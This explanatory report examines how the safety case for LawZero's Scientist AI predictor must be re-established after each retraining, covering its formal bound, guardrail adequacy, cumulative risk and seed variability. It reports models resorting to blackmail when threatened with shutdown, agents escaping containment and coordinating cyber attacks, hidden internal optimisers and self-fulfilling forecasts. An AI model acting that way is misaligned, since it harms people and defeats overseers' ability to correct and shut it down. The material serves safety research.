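# Re-establishing the safety of a scientific world model after each retraining

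## Why does retraining a scientific world model reopen the question of its safety?

A scientific world model is a trained system that represents how the world works and answers questions about it with probabilities. For example, someone might ask how likely a drug is to shorten hospital stays and receive a number between 0 and 1. The system only makes estimates, and its designers give it no goals or tasks to carry out in the world. LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, is designing such a system, called Scientist AI.

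A scientific world model has a neural network at its centre, a mathematical function whose output depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and in LawZero's design they then stay fixed. New findings can change them only if the developer trains again, which produces a new network. Earlier tests examined only the old network. The new one might contain goal-directed behaviour that nobody specified and that the old one lacked, so the question of safety comes up again with every update.

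### How the Scientist AI would work

The design has three stages: rewriting the data, training the network, and deciding which answers to release.

Most text records what somebody chose to write, and some of it is false. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, imagine an internet full of the sentence "the Earth is flat". A model trained on the raw text would learn to repeat the claim. If each sentence were labelled with its source, the same text would only teach the model more about the people who make the claim.

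LawZero calls this rewriting contextualization. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) allows two sorts of record. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of an executed program, or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named source stated something, with the place and date. Most ordinary text is recorded as a communication act by default. "Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth" is therefore a true record, but the network must still assign its own probability to Ptolemy's claim.

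The Predictor, the network that assigns these probabilities, takes a statement *y* and some context *x* and estimates how likely *y* is to be true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the output is 0.05. Language models, by contrast, estimate which words are likely to come next. A second trained component, the Explainer, can propose intermediate statements that bear on a question, like the steps in a proof sketch. The Predictor assigns probabilities to those statements too, and the system averages over the results.

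Training pushes the Predictor towards the posterior, meaning the probabilities that follow from a prior and a fixed dataset by Bayes' rule:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Here P₀ is the prior, a broad set of starting probabilities over possible explanations of the world (for instance, one that favours shorter explanations), and Dₙ is the dataset of *n* records. Nobody can compute Pₙ exactly at this scale, so the developer instead minimises a training objective that reaches zero only when the Predictor matches Pₙ on every question. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest when its answers follow only the posterior. Such an answer can still be wrong, for example where the data are thin.

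The last stage is the Scaffold, ordinary code around the network. It includes a guardrail that withholds an answer when the predicted risk of harm from releasing it is too high. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor estimates a 55% chance. Before releasing that figure, the Scaffold obtains estimates of the chance of a designated harm if it releases the figure and if it releases nothing. The risk from release is 30%, far too high for a toxin, so the user receives a symbol that means "no prediction".

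Bengio and colleagues compare the two estimates as log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), and set a threshold on the difference. If the harm had a 1% chance of occurring anyway, an increase to 30% would raise the log-odds by about 3.7. With a threshold of 1, for example, the Scaffold would withhold the answer.

### How much of it exists

LawZero has published a design and a theoretical argument for it, but has not reported building a full-scale Scientist AI. The paper by Bengio and colleagues lists requirements for contextualization, on which the rest depends, but does not give a completed algorithm. They also treat it as an engineering requirement that the Predictor have the expressive power of a language model, and say they have not verified empirically that current training methods would achieve this.

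In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues described the work as under way, with tests of each component at growing scale. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing from the chip maker NVIDIA to train and evaluate core components of the system. In September, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany to develop it. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a November 2026 magazine piece.

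As of late November 2026, LawZero's research page lists no results from a trained Scientist AI. The newest experiments listed there tested existing language models with 8 to 32 billion weights, which could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity. The list is probably incomplete, since it omits the safety paper itself. Still, anyone who wants evidence on how retraining changes a network has to take it from systems that developers have already built and updated, such as language models and medical software, and then judge how well it applies to a Scientist AI.

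### Where hidden agency could come from

Hidden agency, which LawZero calls "implicit agency", is goal-directed behaviour in a trained network that its designers did not specify and may not see in its answers. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* contrasts it with explicit agency, where a programmer wraps a model in a loop that keeps it acting until a task is done. Anyone can read that loop and switch it off, but a goal encoded in the weights is much harder to find.

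The evidence that training can produce goals nobody specified comes from language models. LawZero cites an experiment in which Anthropic gave models from several companies control of a fictitious firm's email account and then threatened them with shutdown. The models resorted to blackmail. The set-up was contrived, and LawZero notes that Anthropic's Claude model stopped when told to put ethical principles first. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, points to later, less artificial incidents in 2026, in which AI agents escaped containment and coordinated on cyber attacks that nobody had asked for. These systems were trained to imitate people and then to earn rewards. The Scientist AI avoids both kinds of training, so these cases provide little evidence of how often a pure predictor would develop such goals.

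One way a network could acquire goals during training is by imitation. People write to persuade, to get things and to stay alive, and a network that learns to continue their sentences may also learn to pursue those aims. LawZero tries to prevent this with contextualization, which trains the network to explain why somebody wrote a sentence rather than to produce the next one.

Another risk is that if training rewarded a Predictor for how its forecasts turned out after release, it could favour networks that steer events to make their forecasts come true. LawZero gives the example of a Brazilian footballer at the World Cup who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the match, which makes his forecast accurate. The design therefore requires consequence invariance, which means that training never favours a network because of what its answers would bring about. The Predictor may still estimate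 the consequences of its own answers when asked.

The hardest case to exclude is an optimiser that arises inside the network. Training adjusts the weights to reduce error but does not directly constrain how the network reduces it. A network could predict well by running an internal search with its own objective, one that matches accuracy on the training data but diverges from it elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues argue that to cause serious harm, such a network would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that such networks are rare and that training does not favour them, and from this they derive a bound on the probability of getting one, under stated assumptions. They acknowledge a remaining risk that an optimiser in the weights could give generally coherent explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety.

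Fornasiere and colleagues locate the risk in the course of training. The network starts from random weights, with no coherent goals, and training moves it toward a disinterested posterior, which has none either. Between the two, training might produce a goal-directed network, and any real run stops before reaching the posterior because computing power is finite. A developer who retrains takes a new network through this process from the beginning.

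### Why new evidence calls for a new network

Two safety features of the Predictor prevent it from updating itself from news reports, although that would be simpler.

The Predictor is stateless, meaning that its answer depends only on the current question and context, and it keeps no writable memory between questions. A plan that runs over many answers would normally need a record of its progress, which the Predictor cannot keep. Bengio and colleagues present this as a further mitigation and do not rest their argument on it. They seem right not to rely on it, since one fixed set of weights can produce a consistent pattern of wrong answers without any memory between questions.

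The developer also freezes the Predictor's weights after training. If the weights kept changing as the Predictor gave answers and results came in, the answers would help shape its own training data, and the footballer's incentive would return. So the developer fixes the dataset before the run begins, keeps the consequences of the Predictor's answers out of that run, and may not use them to choose between candidate networks. If someone later observes those consequences, they may enter a larger dataset as ordinary records for a subsequent training run.

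**Example: a model trained in January and retrained in April**

In an invented example, a laboratory trains a Scientist AI on records up to the end of January. One question the AI handles is whether drug K reduces deaths from a certain heart disease. Given those records, the posterior probability that it does is 0.30.

Two clinical trials report results in February and March. Their combined results are six times as likely if the drug works as if it does not. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies the odds that it works by six, from 3:7 to 18:7, which raises the probability to 0.72. The January network was not trained on these results, so its output in April is still about 0.30.

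A doctor can work around the problem for one question by putting the trial results into the context. The Predictor then estimates the probability given those results. But the results don't carry over to later questions, and the limit on query length leaves room for a few trials but not for three months of medical literature.

The laboratory therefore adds the new records to the old ones. It enters the measured outcomes of the trials as factual observations, and the investigators' statement that K works as a claim by named authors. The January model's answers may have influenced some of the new records, if a hospital read the figure of 0.30 and dropped a planned study. The design permits such records. The January run could not have rewarded the network for influencing them, because its dataset had already closed.

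When the laboratory retrains the model, it creates a new version. A version is one network with fixed weights, produced by one training run on one dataset.

The April version should differ from the January version. Its answer about drug K should move from 0.30 towards 0.72, and its answers about related drugs should shift too. But the random starting weights, the order of the records and the noise in the training procedure also affect which network training produces, so Bengio and colleagues treat training as a probability distribution over possible runs. A harmful change in, say, the estimates of chemical risk could occur among thousands of changes that the laboratory wanted.

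Starting the April run from the January weights would not settle whether the new model is safe. Training would still change those weights, and the run would no longer start from random weights, which Fornasiere and colleagues rely on to be free of goals.

### Which support survives the retraining

To use the April version, the laboratory needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The use matters because a version that is safe enough for ranking hypotheses in a closed laboratory may be unfit to screen the actions of other AI systems. The laboratory also needs an audit, which is the full set of tests and inspections that a version must pass before anyone uses it.

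LawZero describes its paper as a formal safety case. It adds in its announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), that the case rests on assumptions, gives no absolute guarantee, and does not cover deliberate misuse or isolated honest mistakes. A safety case for an actual version of the model would need to combine the theory with other support. Retraining affects the theory and the other support differently.

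| Support for the claim | What the laboratory had in January | What happens in April |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the training recipe | Contextualized data only; a fixed dataset; no reward for consequences | The recipe carries over if the laboratory followed it again, including for the new records |
| Measurements of one network | Calibration scores, tests of harm estimates, inspection of the weights | They describe the January weights, so the April network needs its own |
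| Limits on how people use the network | Rules on who may ask, which questions the system accepts and when it abstains | The rules carry over unless somebody changes them |

Checking the recipe means reading code, logs and samples of the data, without having to examine the finished network. The work on the training code can be reused for many versions. More testing cannot replace this check. Bengio and colleagues concede that consequence-invariant training is "difficult to test or certify from black-box behavior", that is, from questions and answers alone. However, the recipe only supports a claim about the networks that such training tends to produce, and does not establish which one the April run produced.

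Bengio and colleagues suggest several measurements for a concrete system. An examiner can ask about a claim in factual form and again in the form "someone said that", and check whether the Predictor distinguishes the two. The examiner can also paraphrase or translate a question to check that the probability stays the same, or look for pairs of contradictory statements that both receive high probabilities. Each result concerns the function that one set of weights computes. If the January version passed every test, that may be a reason to expect the retrained April version to pass, but that inference needs separate justification.

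Limits on use look like the most durable support, because code outside the network can enforce them whatever the weights are. Fornasiere and colleagues propose restricting access, accepting only questions in factual form, and refusing questions about how an agent would behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make a drug. The laboratory could apply the same rules to the April version on the day it finishes training.

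The guardrail's threshold is a rule and carries over, but the harm estimates that the Scaffold compares with it come from the Predictor, which retraining changes. In the toxin example, with a 1% baseline and a threshold of 1, the January network put the risk from release at 30%. If the April network put it at 1.2%, the log-odds would be only about 0.2 above the baseline, and the Scaffold would release the answer even though nobody had changed the guardrail's code. The laboratory would have to measure the April network's harm estimates again to discover the shift.

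## What does the formal safety argument promise for each training run?

Before the laboratory tests its April network, it has a general argument from Bengio and colleagues that, under stated assumptions, a training run that follows their recipe is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. In its announcement of the paper, LawZero calls the chance "extremely small". The upper limit on that chance is the share of networks that are dangerous before training, multiplied by the largest factor by which training can increase that share.

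Like other support that comes from the recipe, this limit does not describe the particular network the run produced. A fuse factory may know that at most one fuse in 10,000 is faulty, but a buyer still has to test a fuse to find out whether it works.

### What counts as a dangerous Predictor

The designers begin by naming a harmful event, H, such as somebody making a toxin with the system's help, or operators losing the ability to inspect the system or shut it down. Bengio and colleagues leave this choice to people and do not claim to have solved the problem of how to make it.

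They then compare two policies over the whole period of use. Under one, the Scaffold releases every answer that passes the guardrail. Under the other, it always returns "no prediction". The residual risk of a Predictor Q is the amount by which the first policy raises the log-odds of H above the second, or zero if it does not raise them:

a_H(Q) = max(0, logit Pₙ(H | guarded answers of Q) − logit Pₙ(H | no answers at all))

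Here logit p is the log-odds of p. A Predictor is dangerous if its residual risk exceeds A_safe, a limit the designers also choose. This limit applies to all the answers together, whereas the guardrail's threshold applies to each answer separately.

For example, suppose H has a chance of 1 in 1,000 if the system gives no answers, and A_safe is 0.5. The odds may then rise by a factor of about 1.65, to roughly 1.65 in 1,000. A network whose released answers raised the chance to 3 in 1,000 would have a residual risk of 1.1, so it would count as dangerous.

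The definition counts a network as dangerous if it exceeds the limit for any reason, such as having a hidden goal or merely being bad at estimating harm. Both probabilities come from the posterior Pₙ, not from the network's own estimates. Since nobody can compute Pₙ exactly, nobody can calculate exactly whether a given network is dangerous.

### How the bound works

A network's loss is its value on the training objective. Bengio and colleagues divide the range of losses into narrow intervals and call the networks in each interval a loss band. One band might contain all networks with a loss between 0.30 and 0.31.

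Random networks predict badly and trained ones predict well, so comparing them directly would mostly show the difference in accuracy. Each band contains networks that predict about equally well, so one can ask what share of them is dangerous without large differences in accuracy distorting the answer.

R_shell is the largest such share in any band before training, when the weights are still random. Very few random networks predict well, so the low-loss bands contain only a tiny part of the starting distribution, but R_shell still takes the share within them into account.

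C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a band. The bound is then:

probability that training gives a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The overall probability is an average of each band's dangerous share, weighted by how likely the trained network is to land in that band. In every band, the dangerous share is at most R_shell before training, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so the overall probability is at most C_bad × R_shell.

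With invented values of 1 in 1,000,000 for R_shell and 100 for C_bad, the bound would be 1 in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues give no numerical value for either factor or their product, and they say neither factor is directly computable in practice.

The bound holds at every training step, so it also covers a run that stops well short of the posterior. For readers who doubt that C_bad is small, there is a simpler result that doesn't depend on C_bad, but it applies only in the limit of unlimited computing power, which no real run reaches. In that limit, the network approaches the posterior, and the system is safe if the guardrail works well enough with the posterior's own estimates.

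### Why dangerous networks might be rare

The argument covers only harms that a single wrong answer is unlikely to cause, so it can treat coordinated errors as a condition for danger.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a Predictor that screens the replies of a mental-health chatbot. In their example, the chatbot severely damages the health of 100 users only if each receives 100 replies that the Predictor should have blocked. If 1% of the networks in a band make any given one of these 10,000 errors, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

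This is meant only to give a sense of scale, and the bound does not assume independence. The errors would probably be related because the same weights are used to judge every reply. A single misconception, such as that flattery never harms anyone, could let all 10,000 through. If the errors always occurred together, the share would be 1%.

An appendix to the paper gives a more careful estimate based on geometry. It treats each network's errors as an arrow in a space with d dimensions, roughly one for each question. Of these, m matter for the harm. In the simplest case the arrows point in all directions equally often, and on average a fraction m/d of the squared error lies in the harmful dimensions. The chance that this fraction reaches some higher value v is at most:

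exp(−(d/2) × D), where D = v ln(v/b) + (1−v) ln((1−v)/(1−b)) and b = m/d

Suppose there are 10,000 dimensions and 100 of them matter for the harm, so the average fraction is 1%. If a network becomes dangerous at 2%, the chance is at most about e^−19.6, or 3 in a billion. If it becomes dangerous only at 50%, the chance is at most about e^−8,000.

Three further terms can work against this rarity. The full bound for one band is:

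dangerous share after training ≤ exp(K_train + K_start + ln N − S)

S is the rarity exponent, which is 19.6 or 8,000 in the example. N is the number of different error patterns that could lead to the harm. K_start measures how much more the real starting distribution favours dangerous networks than an even spread would, and K_train measures how much training favours them.

Bengio and colleagues expect K_train and ln N to grow at most in proportion to m, which is much smaller than d, but that limit may not be enough. In the example m is 100, so a K_train of 20 would cancel an exponent of 19.6 but would hardly matter against one of 8,000. The strength of the argument depends on how much of its error a network must concentrate on the harm before it becomes dangerous. Bengio and colleagues give no figure for this, but they acknowledge that the rarity can collapse if the harmful errors lie in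 directions that barely affect the loss.

Some networks might be dangerous without any coordination. A network that had learned chemistry, but not what people do with chemical advice, might estimate the same risk whether the Scaffold released an answer or withheld it. The difference would be zero, which is below any positive threshold, so the Scaffold would release everything.

The design guards against this by requiring that questions about harm carry a minimum weight in training. How much this helps depends on the weight. If harm questions carry 1% of the total weight, an average loss of 1 on them adds only 0.01 to a network's total loss. A network that does this badly on harm questions could therefore fall in the same low-loss band as much safer ones.

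### What could refute the argument

Bengio and colleagues propose a way to test the claim that R_shell is small. A developer would train many networks from independent random starts, record which loss bands they fall in, and search those bands for dangerous networks. If the developer found many dangerous networks in one narrow band, the claim would be false.

They also suggest testing whether training favours dangerous networks. A developer would compare networks with similar losses and check whether the quantities that steer training predict a stand-in measure of danger. These quantities include the gradients, which determine how training changes the weights, and the curvature of the loss. If they predicted danger well, training could favour dangerous networks and C_bad might be large.

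The paper acknowledges that such experiments can refute a small R_shell but cannot establish it on their own. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 30,000 independent runs with no dangerous network among them, and a reliable way to recognise danger in each. That may be possible with small networks, but it is hard to imagine at full scale.

### Which premises does retraining reopen?

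The April run uses the January recipe with a larger dataset. Some of the argument's premises depend only on the recipe, but others depend on the data or the trained weights.

| What settles the premise | Premises | What the laboratory has to do in April |
|---|---|---|
| The recipe | The prior; an objective that is zero only at the posterior; the distribution of random starting weights; no training or selection of networks by their consequences | Confirm that the run followed the recipe |
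| The dataset | The posterior; the loss bands; R_shell and C_bad; which questions bear on the harm; whether the guardrail is adequate | Make the argument again for the new data |
| The trained weights | How close the network is to the posterior; whether it reads factual statements as intended; whether it is dangerous | Measure the new network |

R_shell depends on the dataset, even though it describes networks before training, because the posterior determines both a network's loss and whether the network is dangerous. When new records change the posterior, the same random weights can move to another band, or from safe to dangerous. C_bad can also change, because the gradients are computed from the data.

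The laboratory would need an argument that three months of new records leave both factors almost unchanged. That may well be true, but Bengio and colleagues do not derive a limit on how much the factors can change when the dataset grows.

New records also bring a risk that the analysis does not cover. Somebody might engineer the data so that even an honest posterior leads to harm, and each retraining gives them another opportunity because it adds new material.

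Starting the April run from the January weights would also change a premise in the first row. The formula would still apply to the new starting distribution, but the argument that R_shell is small depends on random starting weights. The design also rules out starting from a pre-trained language model.

#### When the guardrail is inadequate for a perfect network

Guardrail adequacy is the condition that the exact posterior, used with the guardrail, has residual risk within A_safe. It can fail because the guardrail checks one answer at a time, and small increases in risk may add up across many answers.

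**Example: the same guardrail in January and April**

The guardrail withholds any answer that raises the log-odds of harm by 0.01 or more. The limit on the total increase from all answers is 0.5. In January, users ask 100 questions about making a compound, and each answer raises the log-odds by 0.004. If the increases add up, they total 0.4, which is within the limit.

By April, new publications have made the answers more precise, and each one now raises the log-odds by 0.009. The guardrail still releases them all, but the total is 0.9, which puts the system over the limit even though nobody has changed the Scaffold and the April network may match the new posterior perfectly.

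Bengio and colleagues say that a developer must check or assume adequacy for each harmful event and each way of using the system. They suggest dividing the overall limit among the answers, using either a lower threshold or a running budget. Before doing this, the developer must show how the individual increases combine.

An inadequate guardrail would also undermine the bound. If the exact posterior is dangerous, networks very close to it probably are too. The lowest-loss bands would then be full of dangerous networks, and R_shell could be close to 1. Better training would not help, because it would bring the network closer to the dangerous posterior.

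### How does the risk add up over many versions?

A small bound for one run can become a substantial one over many. Suppose the bound is 1 in 10,000 and the laboratory retrains every week for ten years, which makes 520 runs. The chance that at least one run produces a dangerous version is at most the sum of the separate chances:

520 × 0.0001 = 0.052, or 5.2%

With monthly retraining the figure would be 1.2%. To keep it at 1% with weekly retraining, the laboratory would need a bound of about 1 in 52,000 per run. These figures are for the chance that training produces a dangerous version, which an audit might catch before anybody uses it.

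The sum is valid whether or not the runs are independent. If they were independent and each had exactly a 1 in 10,000 chance, the total would be 5.1%, almost the same as the sum. Real runs would share code and most of their data, so one cause could affect many of them.

Shared causes make it less likely that at least one version is dangerous, but they increase how many are likely to be dangerous if any are. In the extreme case, a shared cause makes all 520 versions dangerous or none of them. The chance of at least one dangerous version then falls to 0.01%, but if one were dangerous, the laboratory would have dangerous versions for the whole ten years. The expected number of dangerous versions is 0.052 with or without shared causes.

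Doubt about the argument itself also raises these limits. Suppose the laboratory thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument fails for its recipe, and assumes the worst if it does. The limit for a single run rises from 0.01% to about 1%. The ten-year limit rises only from 5.2% to about 6.1%, because all the runs share the same recipe and the 1% is therefore added only once.

Doubts about the dataset are different because they can arise anew with each retraining. A 0.1% chance per retraining that the guardrail has become inadequate could add up to 52% over 520 runs at most. The true figure would probably be lower, because each weekly dataset consists mostly of the previous one.

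The risks from versions that stay within A_safe may also add up. If the total risk is the sum of each version's contribution, a ten-year limit of 0.5 leaves about 0.001 for each of 520 weekly versions. A version used for a week has less time to do harm than one used for years, so it may need a smaller share of the limit. But Bengio and colleagues note that a lower A_safe usually makes more networks count as dangerous, which may raise R_shell.

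The laboratory should also be careful about keeping the January version in service alongside the April one, because the guarantee covers a single Predictor. The paper leaves systems of several interacting Predictors to future work.

### Could a network exploit effects that its training data never showed?

In an Alignment Forum post on oracles (AI systems that only answer questions), Rubi and Johannes note that historical training data contains no case in which the oracle's own answer changed the outcome. A network trained on this data might learn to predict as if its answer had no effect, or it might learn to take the effect into account and give the answer that is easiest to make true. Both networks could fit the data equally well, so the data would not determine which one training produces.

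Their example is a trusted oracle that predicts the stock market. Either forecast comes true because people act on it. They buy if the oracle predicts a rise, which pushes prices up, and sell if it predicts a fall, which pushes prices down.

Accuracy alone can favour one self-fulfilling forecast over another. Suppose a forecast of 50% leaves the chance of a market rise at 50%, while a forecast of 95% raises it to 95%. Both forecasts are correct once released, but under the usual logarithmic loss, the expected loss is 0.69 for the first and 0.20 for the second. A network that accounted for its own influence would choose the second and move the market. Rubi and Johannes think that an oracle that ignores all such effects is unlikely to arise by default, and they do not know how to make training favour one.

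The Scientist AI design supplies some of the missing cases. Bengio and colleagues propose creating small artificial situations in which a released prediction affects the outcome, and adding the results to the dataset. They also train the Predictor on questions about what would happen if the system released a given number. In the stock example, it would predict that either 50% or 95% would prove correct if released. The Scaffold would then choose between them using written criteria, such as which has the lower estimated harm.

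The objective should also penalise a network that distorts its answers, since the loss is zero only if every answer matches the posterior. This argument is convincing for an ideal objective, but a real run can train on only some of the possible questions, and for most questions about the future no record contains the right answer. A network might learn to ignore its own influence in the artificial cases and still exploit it elsewhere.

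LawZero claims more than the bound supports when it writes that its training "does not produce a schemer". The bound limits the probability that training produces one but does not rule it out.

The formal definition of consequence invariance also leaves a gap. It requires training to treat networks alike if they differ only by a swap of future outcomes that are equivalent under the prior. Bengio and colleagues illustrate it with a number that moves up or down by one at each step, where the forecast affects the direction. Up and down are mirror images, so a network that respects the symmetry cannot steer the number towards 5 from both sides without also steering it towards −5. But it can steer the number towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

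The paper notes this exception and states that it does not analyse how much protection such symmetries give when people ask real questions in ordinary language. It requires only the training process to have the symmetry, and the finished network may break it through ordinary errors.

### Does rarity at the start predict what training finds?

Gradient descent adjusts a network's weights step by step to reduce the loss, so it does not pick networks at random. It routinely finds accurate networks, even though they are extremely rare among random ones. The rarity of dangerous networks may therefore be weak evidence that training will avoid them.

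Bengio and colleagues reply that training finds accurate networks because the loss shows at each step which changes improve accuracy, but that no such signal leads towards a hidden harmful plan. They compare the plan to a needle in a haystack, which a search finds reliably only if there is some sign of getting closer. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) likewise argued that agentic predictors make up an exponentially small part of the space of predictors.

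The reply deals well with the idea that training would aim directly at harm, but it is weaker against an indirect route, as the paper acknowledges. Training rewards coherence and fit to the data, and dangerous networks might also have those qualities. If an internal search with its own objective were an efficient way to predict well, training could find networks that contain such a search far more often than random sampling within the same loss band would.

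Training multiplies the share of accurate networks by an enormous factor, so C_bad could conceivably be very large too. If R_shell were 1 in 1,000,000 and C_bad were 1,000,000, the bound would be 1 and would exclude nothing. The theorem assumes only that C_bad is finite, and the paper's argument that it is small is informal. The paper suggests that adding controlled noise during training might keep networks from concentrating on the dangerous set, but says that the effect on C_bad still needs theoretical and experimental study.

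## How much can two training runs differ?

The formal bound treats training as a random process that could produce many different networks. Researchers can observe some of this randomness by training several networks with the same recipe and comparing them. The evidence so far comes from language models and image classifiers, not a Scientist AI.

Two Predictors trained on the same dataset have the same target posterior. If both matched it, they would give identical answers, so any difference between them is an error in at least one. For example, if one run gives drug K a probability of 0.60 and another gives 0.80, at least one of them is off by 0.10 or more, whatever the posterior is. Agreement is some evidence that both runs are right, but not proof, because both can make the same mistake.

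Repeated training runs on the same data show roughly how much of the difference between the January and April networks could be due to chance rather than the new records.

### Runs that differ only in their random seed

A random seed is a number that sets the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) measured the seed's effect by comparing 50 language-model training runs, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. These models were trained only to predict the next piece of text, not to follow instructions or carry out tasks, so they resemble a Predictor more than a chatbot does.

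Models of the same size got similar average scores on multiple-choice tests, with few exceptions, but often chose different answers to the same question. Van der Wal's team measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and it settled at about 0.5. At that level, two models would choose the same option about 62% of the time on questions with four equally popular options.

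Two of the 50 runs were outliers, both among the ten at the largest size. Their loss jumped during training and their accuracy dropped. Statistics of their weights began to look unusual long before the scores fell, but van der Wal and colleagues could predict a run's final performance from such statistics only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps. A laboratory would notice failures like these in ordinary tests, but it could miss hidden agency, which might not lower the scores at all.

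Average scores also seem stable in somewhat larger models. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports averages of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds of a model with 3 billion weights.

But an average can hide large differences on single tasks. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that on some tasks, runs split into those that learn the task and those that fail, and the mean of a few seeds does not reveal the split. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) links the jump from failure to success to the moment when a run learns which earlier words to use for the task. If estimating chemical risk were such a skill, the January network might have it while the April network lacks it, even if their average scores were almost the same.

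A Predictor's output is a probability, so differences in probabilities matter more here than differences in chosen answers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured these differences among five of the ten seeds at each PolyPythias size. For a period early in training, the networks became less alike even though each was getting better at predicting the text. The larger models later became more alike again, while the smallest never did.

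The networks agreed most on frequent words and on grammatical words such as "the". On rare words, they differed more after training than they had with random weights. The names of drugs, genes and compounds are mostly rare words, so two scientific models may well differ most on the specialised questions people would ask them.

#### Does the variation disappear in larger models?

It shrinks slowly. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, compared language models of many sizes and found that the disagreement between them follows an approximate power law:

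disagreement ∝ N^(−γ), with γ between about 0.08 and 0.20

N is the number of weights. With these exponents, making the model ten times larger reduces disagreement by 17% to 37%. If the trend continued, making it a thousand times larger would still leave between a quarter and nearly 60% of the original disagreement.

In the small character-level models tested, more training data had little effect on disagreement between runs after an early stage. Disagreement was higher on specialised material such as chemical notation and mathematical proofs, sometimes by several times.

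As size increased, the errors that all runs share fell faster than the disagreement between runs. This helps accuracy, but some shared errors remain, and comparing runs cannot reveal them.

Saving the seed would not be enough to recreate a network either. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied 75 pretraining runs and found that which harmful requests a safety-trained model refused depended much more on its particular run than on its data. Repeating a run with the same seed did little to make the two models refuse the same requests.

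### Equal test scores can hide different behaviour

Researchers had noticed the problem well before these studies. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model that Google had already trained, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing network, usually on a smaller dataset. The copies all started from the same BERT weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small final layer.

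On the ordinary test, the copies were almost equally accurate. McCoy's team then tested them on sentence pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". The second sentence does not follow from the first, but a model that mainly checks for shared words will conclude that it does. Some copies got every such pair wrong, and the best got about two thirds right.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes two groups among these copies. One group used sentence structure, and the other treated a sentence roughly as an unordered collection of words. The groups lay in separate regions of low loss, with no easy path between them.

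D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on ordinary test data. These networks may behave very differently on unfamiliar data. The team trained 50 image classifiers of a standard type, ResNet-50, and 30 of a larger type, BiT, and tested them on distorted pictures.

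| Networks | Accuracy on the ordinary test | Accuracy on an unusual test |
|---|---|---|
| 100 BERT copies (McCoy and colleagues) | 83.6% to 84.8% | Subject and object swapped: 0.0% to 66.2% |
| 50 ResNet-50 classifiers (D'Amour and colleagues) | Mean 75.9%, standard deviation 0.1 points | Pixelated images: mean 19.7%, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| 30 BiT classifiers (D'Amour and colleagues) | Mean 86.2%, standard deviation 0.1 points | Images with altered contrast: mean 46.2%, standard deviation 1.9 points |

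Accuracy on the ordinary images gave little indication of which classifiers would do well on the distorted ones.

The same paper includes a medical example that is closer to a Predictor because it concerns probabilities. The team fine-tuned ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random starting weights. They then checked whether the networks were well calibrated. For example, the disease should be present in about 70% of the cases that a network gives a 70% probability. Two of the networks had nearly identical calibration on the four types of camera in the training data but differed markedly on photographs from a fifth type.

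Training data leave some questions open, and chance influences how a network answers them. This explanation does not depend on goals, and none of these networks was an agent or a chatbot. A Scientist AI would have the same problem wherever its training questions were sparse, though its much broader data might leave fewer gaps than a set of retinal photographs does. Still, if the laboratory tested both versions only on familiar topics, it would learn little from equal calibration scores about their estimates for, say, a new class of pathogen.

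### Small changes in the data can have broad effects

Retraining also changes the data, and new records can affect how the model behaves on subjects they don't cover. In emergent misalignment, for example, fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task makes it behave badly on many other questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven across questions.

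Chance affects when misalignment appears during training. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), reinforcement learning on a task about risky advice raised misalignment almost to its maximum, both on that task and on unrelated questions. The rise began at widely different points in training for different random seeds.

The same paper tested ways to stop the bad behaviour from spreading, mostly by giving the model special training beforehand. Only one set of training texts worked with every seed. The other sets, and a simpler method based on prompts, each failed with at least one seed. A developer who tested only a single run could easily mistake an unreliable measure for a reliable one.

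Ordinary fine-tuning also produces different results from run to run. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) repeated each fine-tuning run with five seeds and scored how often the models complied with harmful requests. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with about a billion weights scored from 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the seed.

The data matter as well as the seed. Zhang and colleagues varied the learning schedule, looking for runs that learned the narrow task equally well with less misalignment elsewhere, but found no strong examples.

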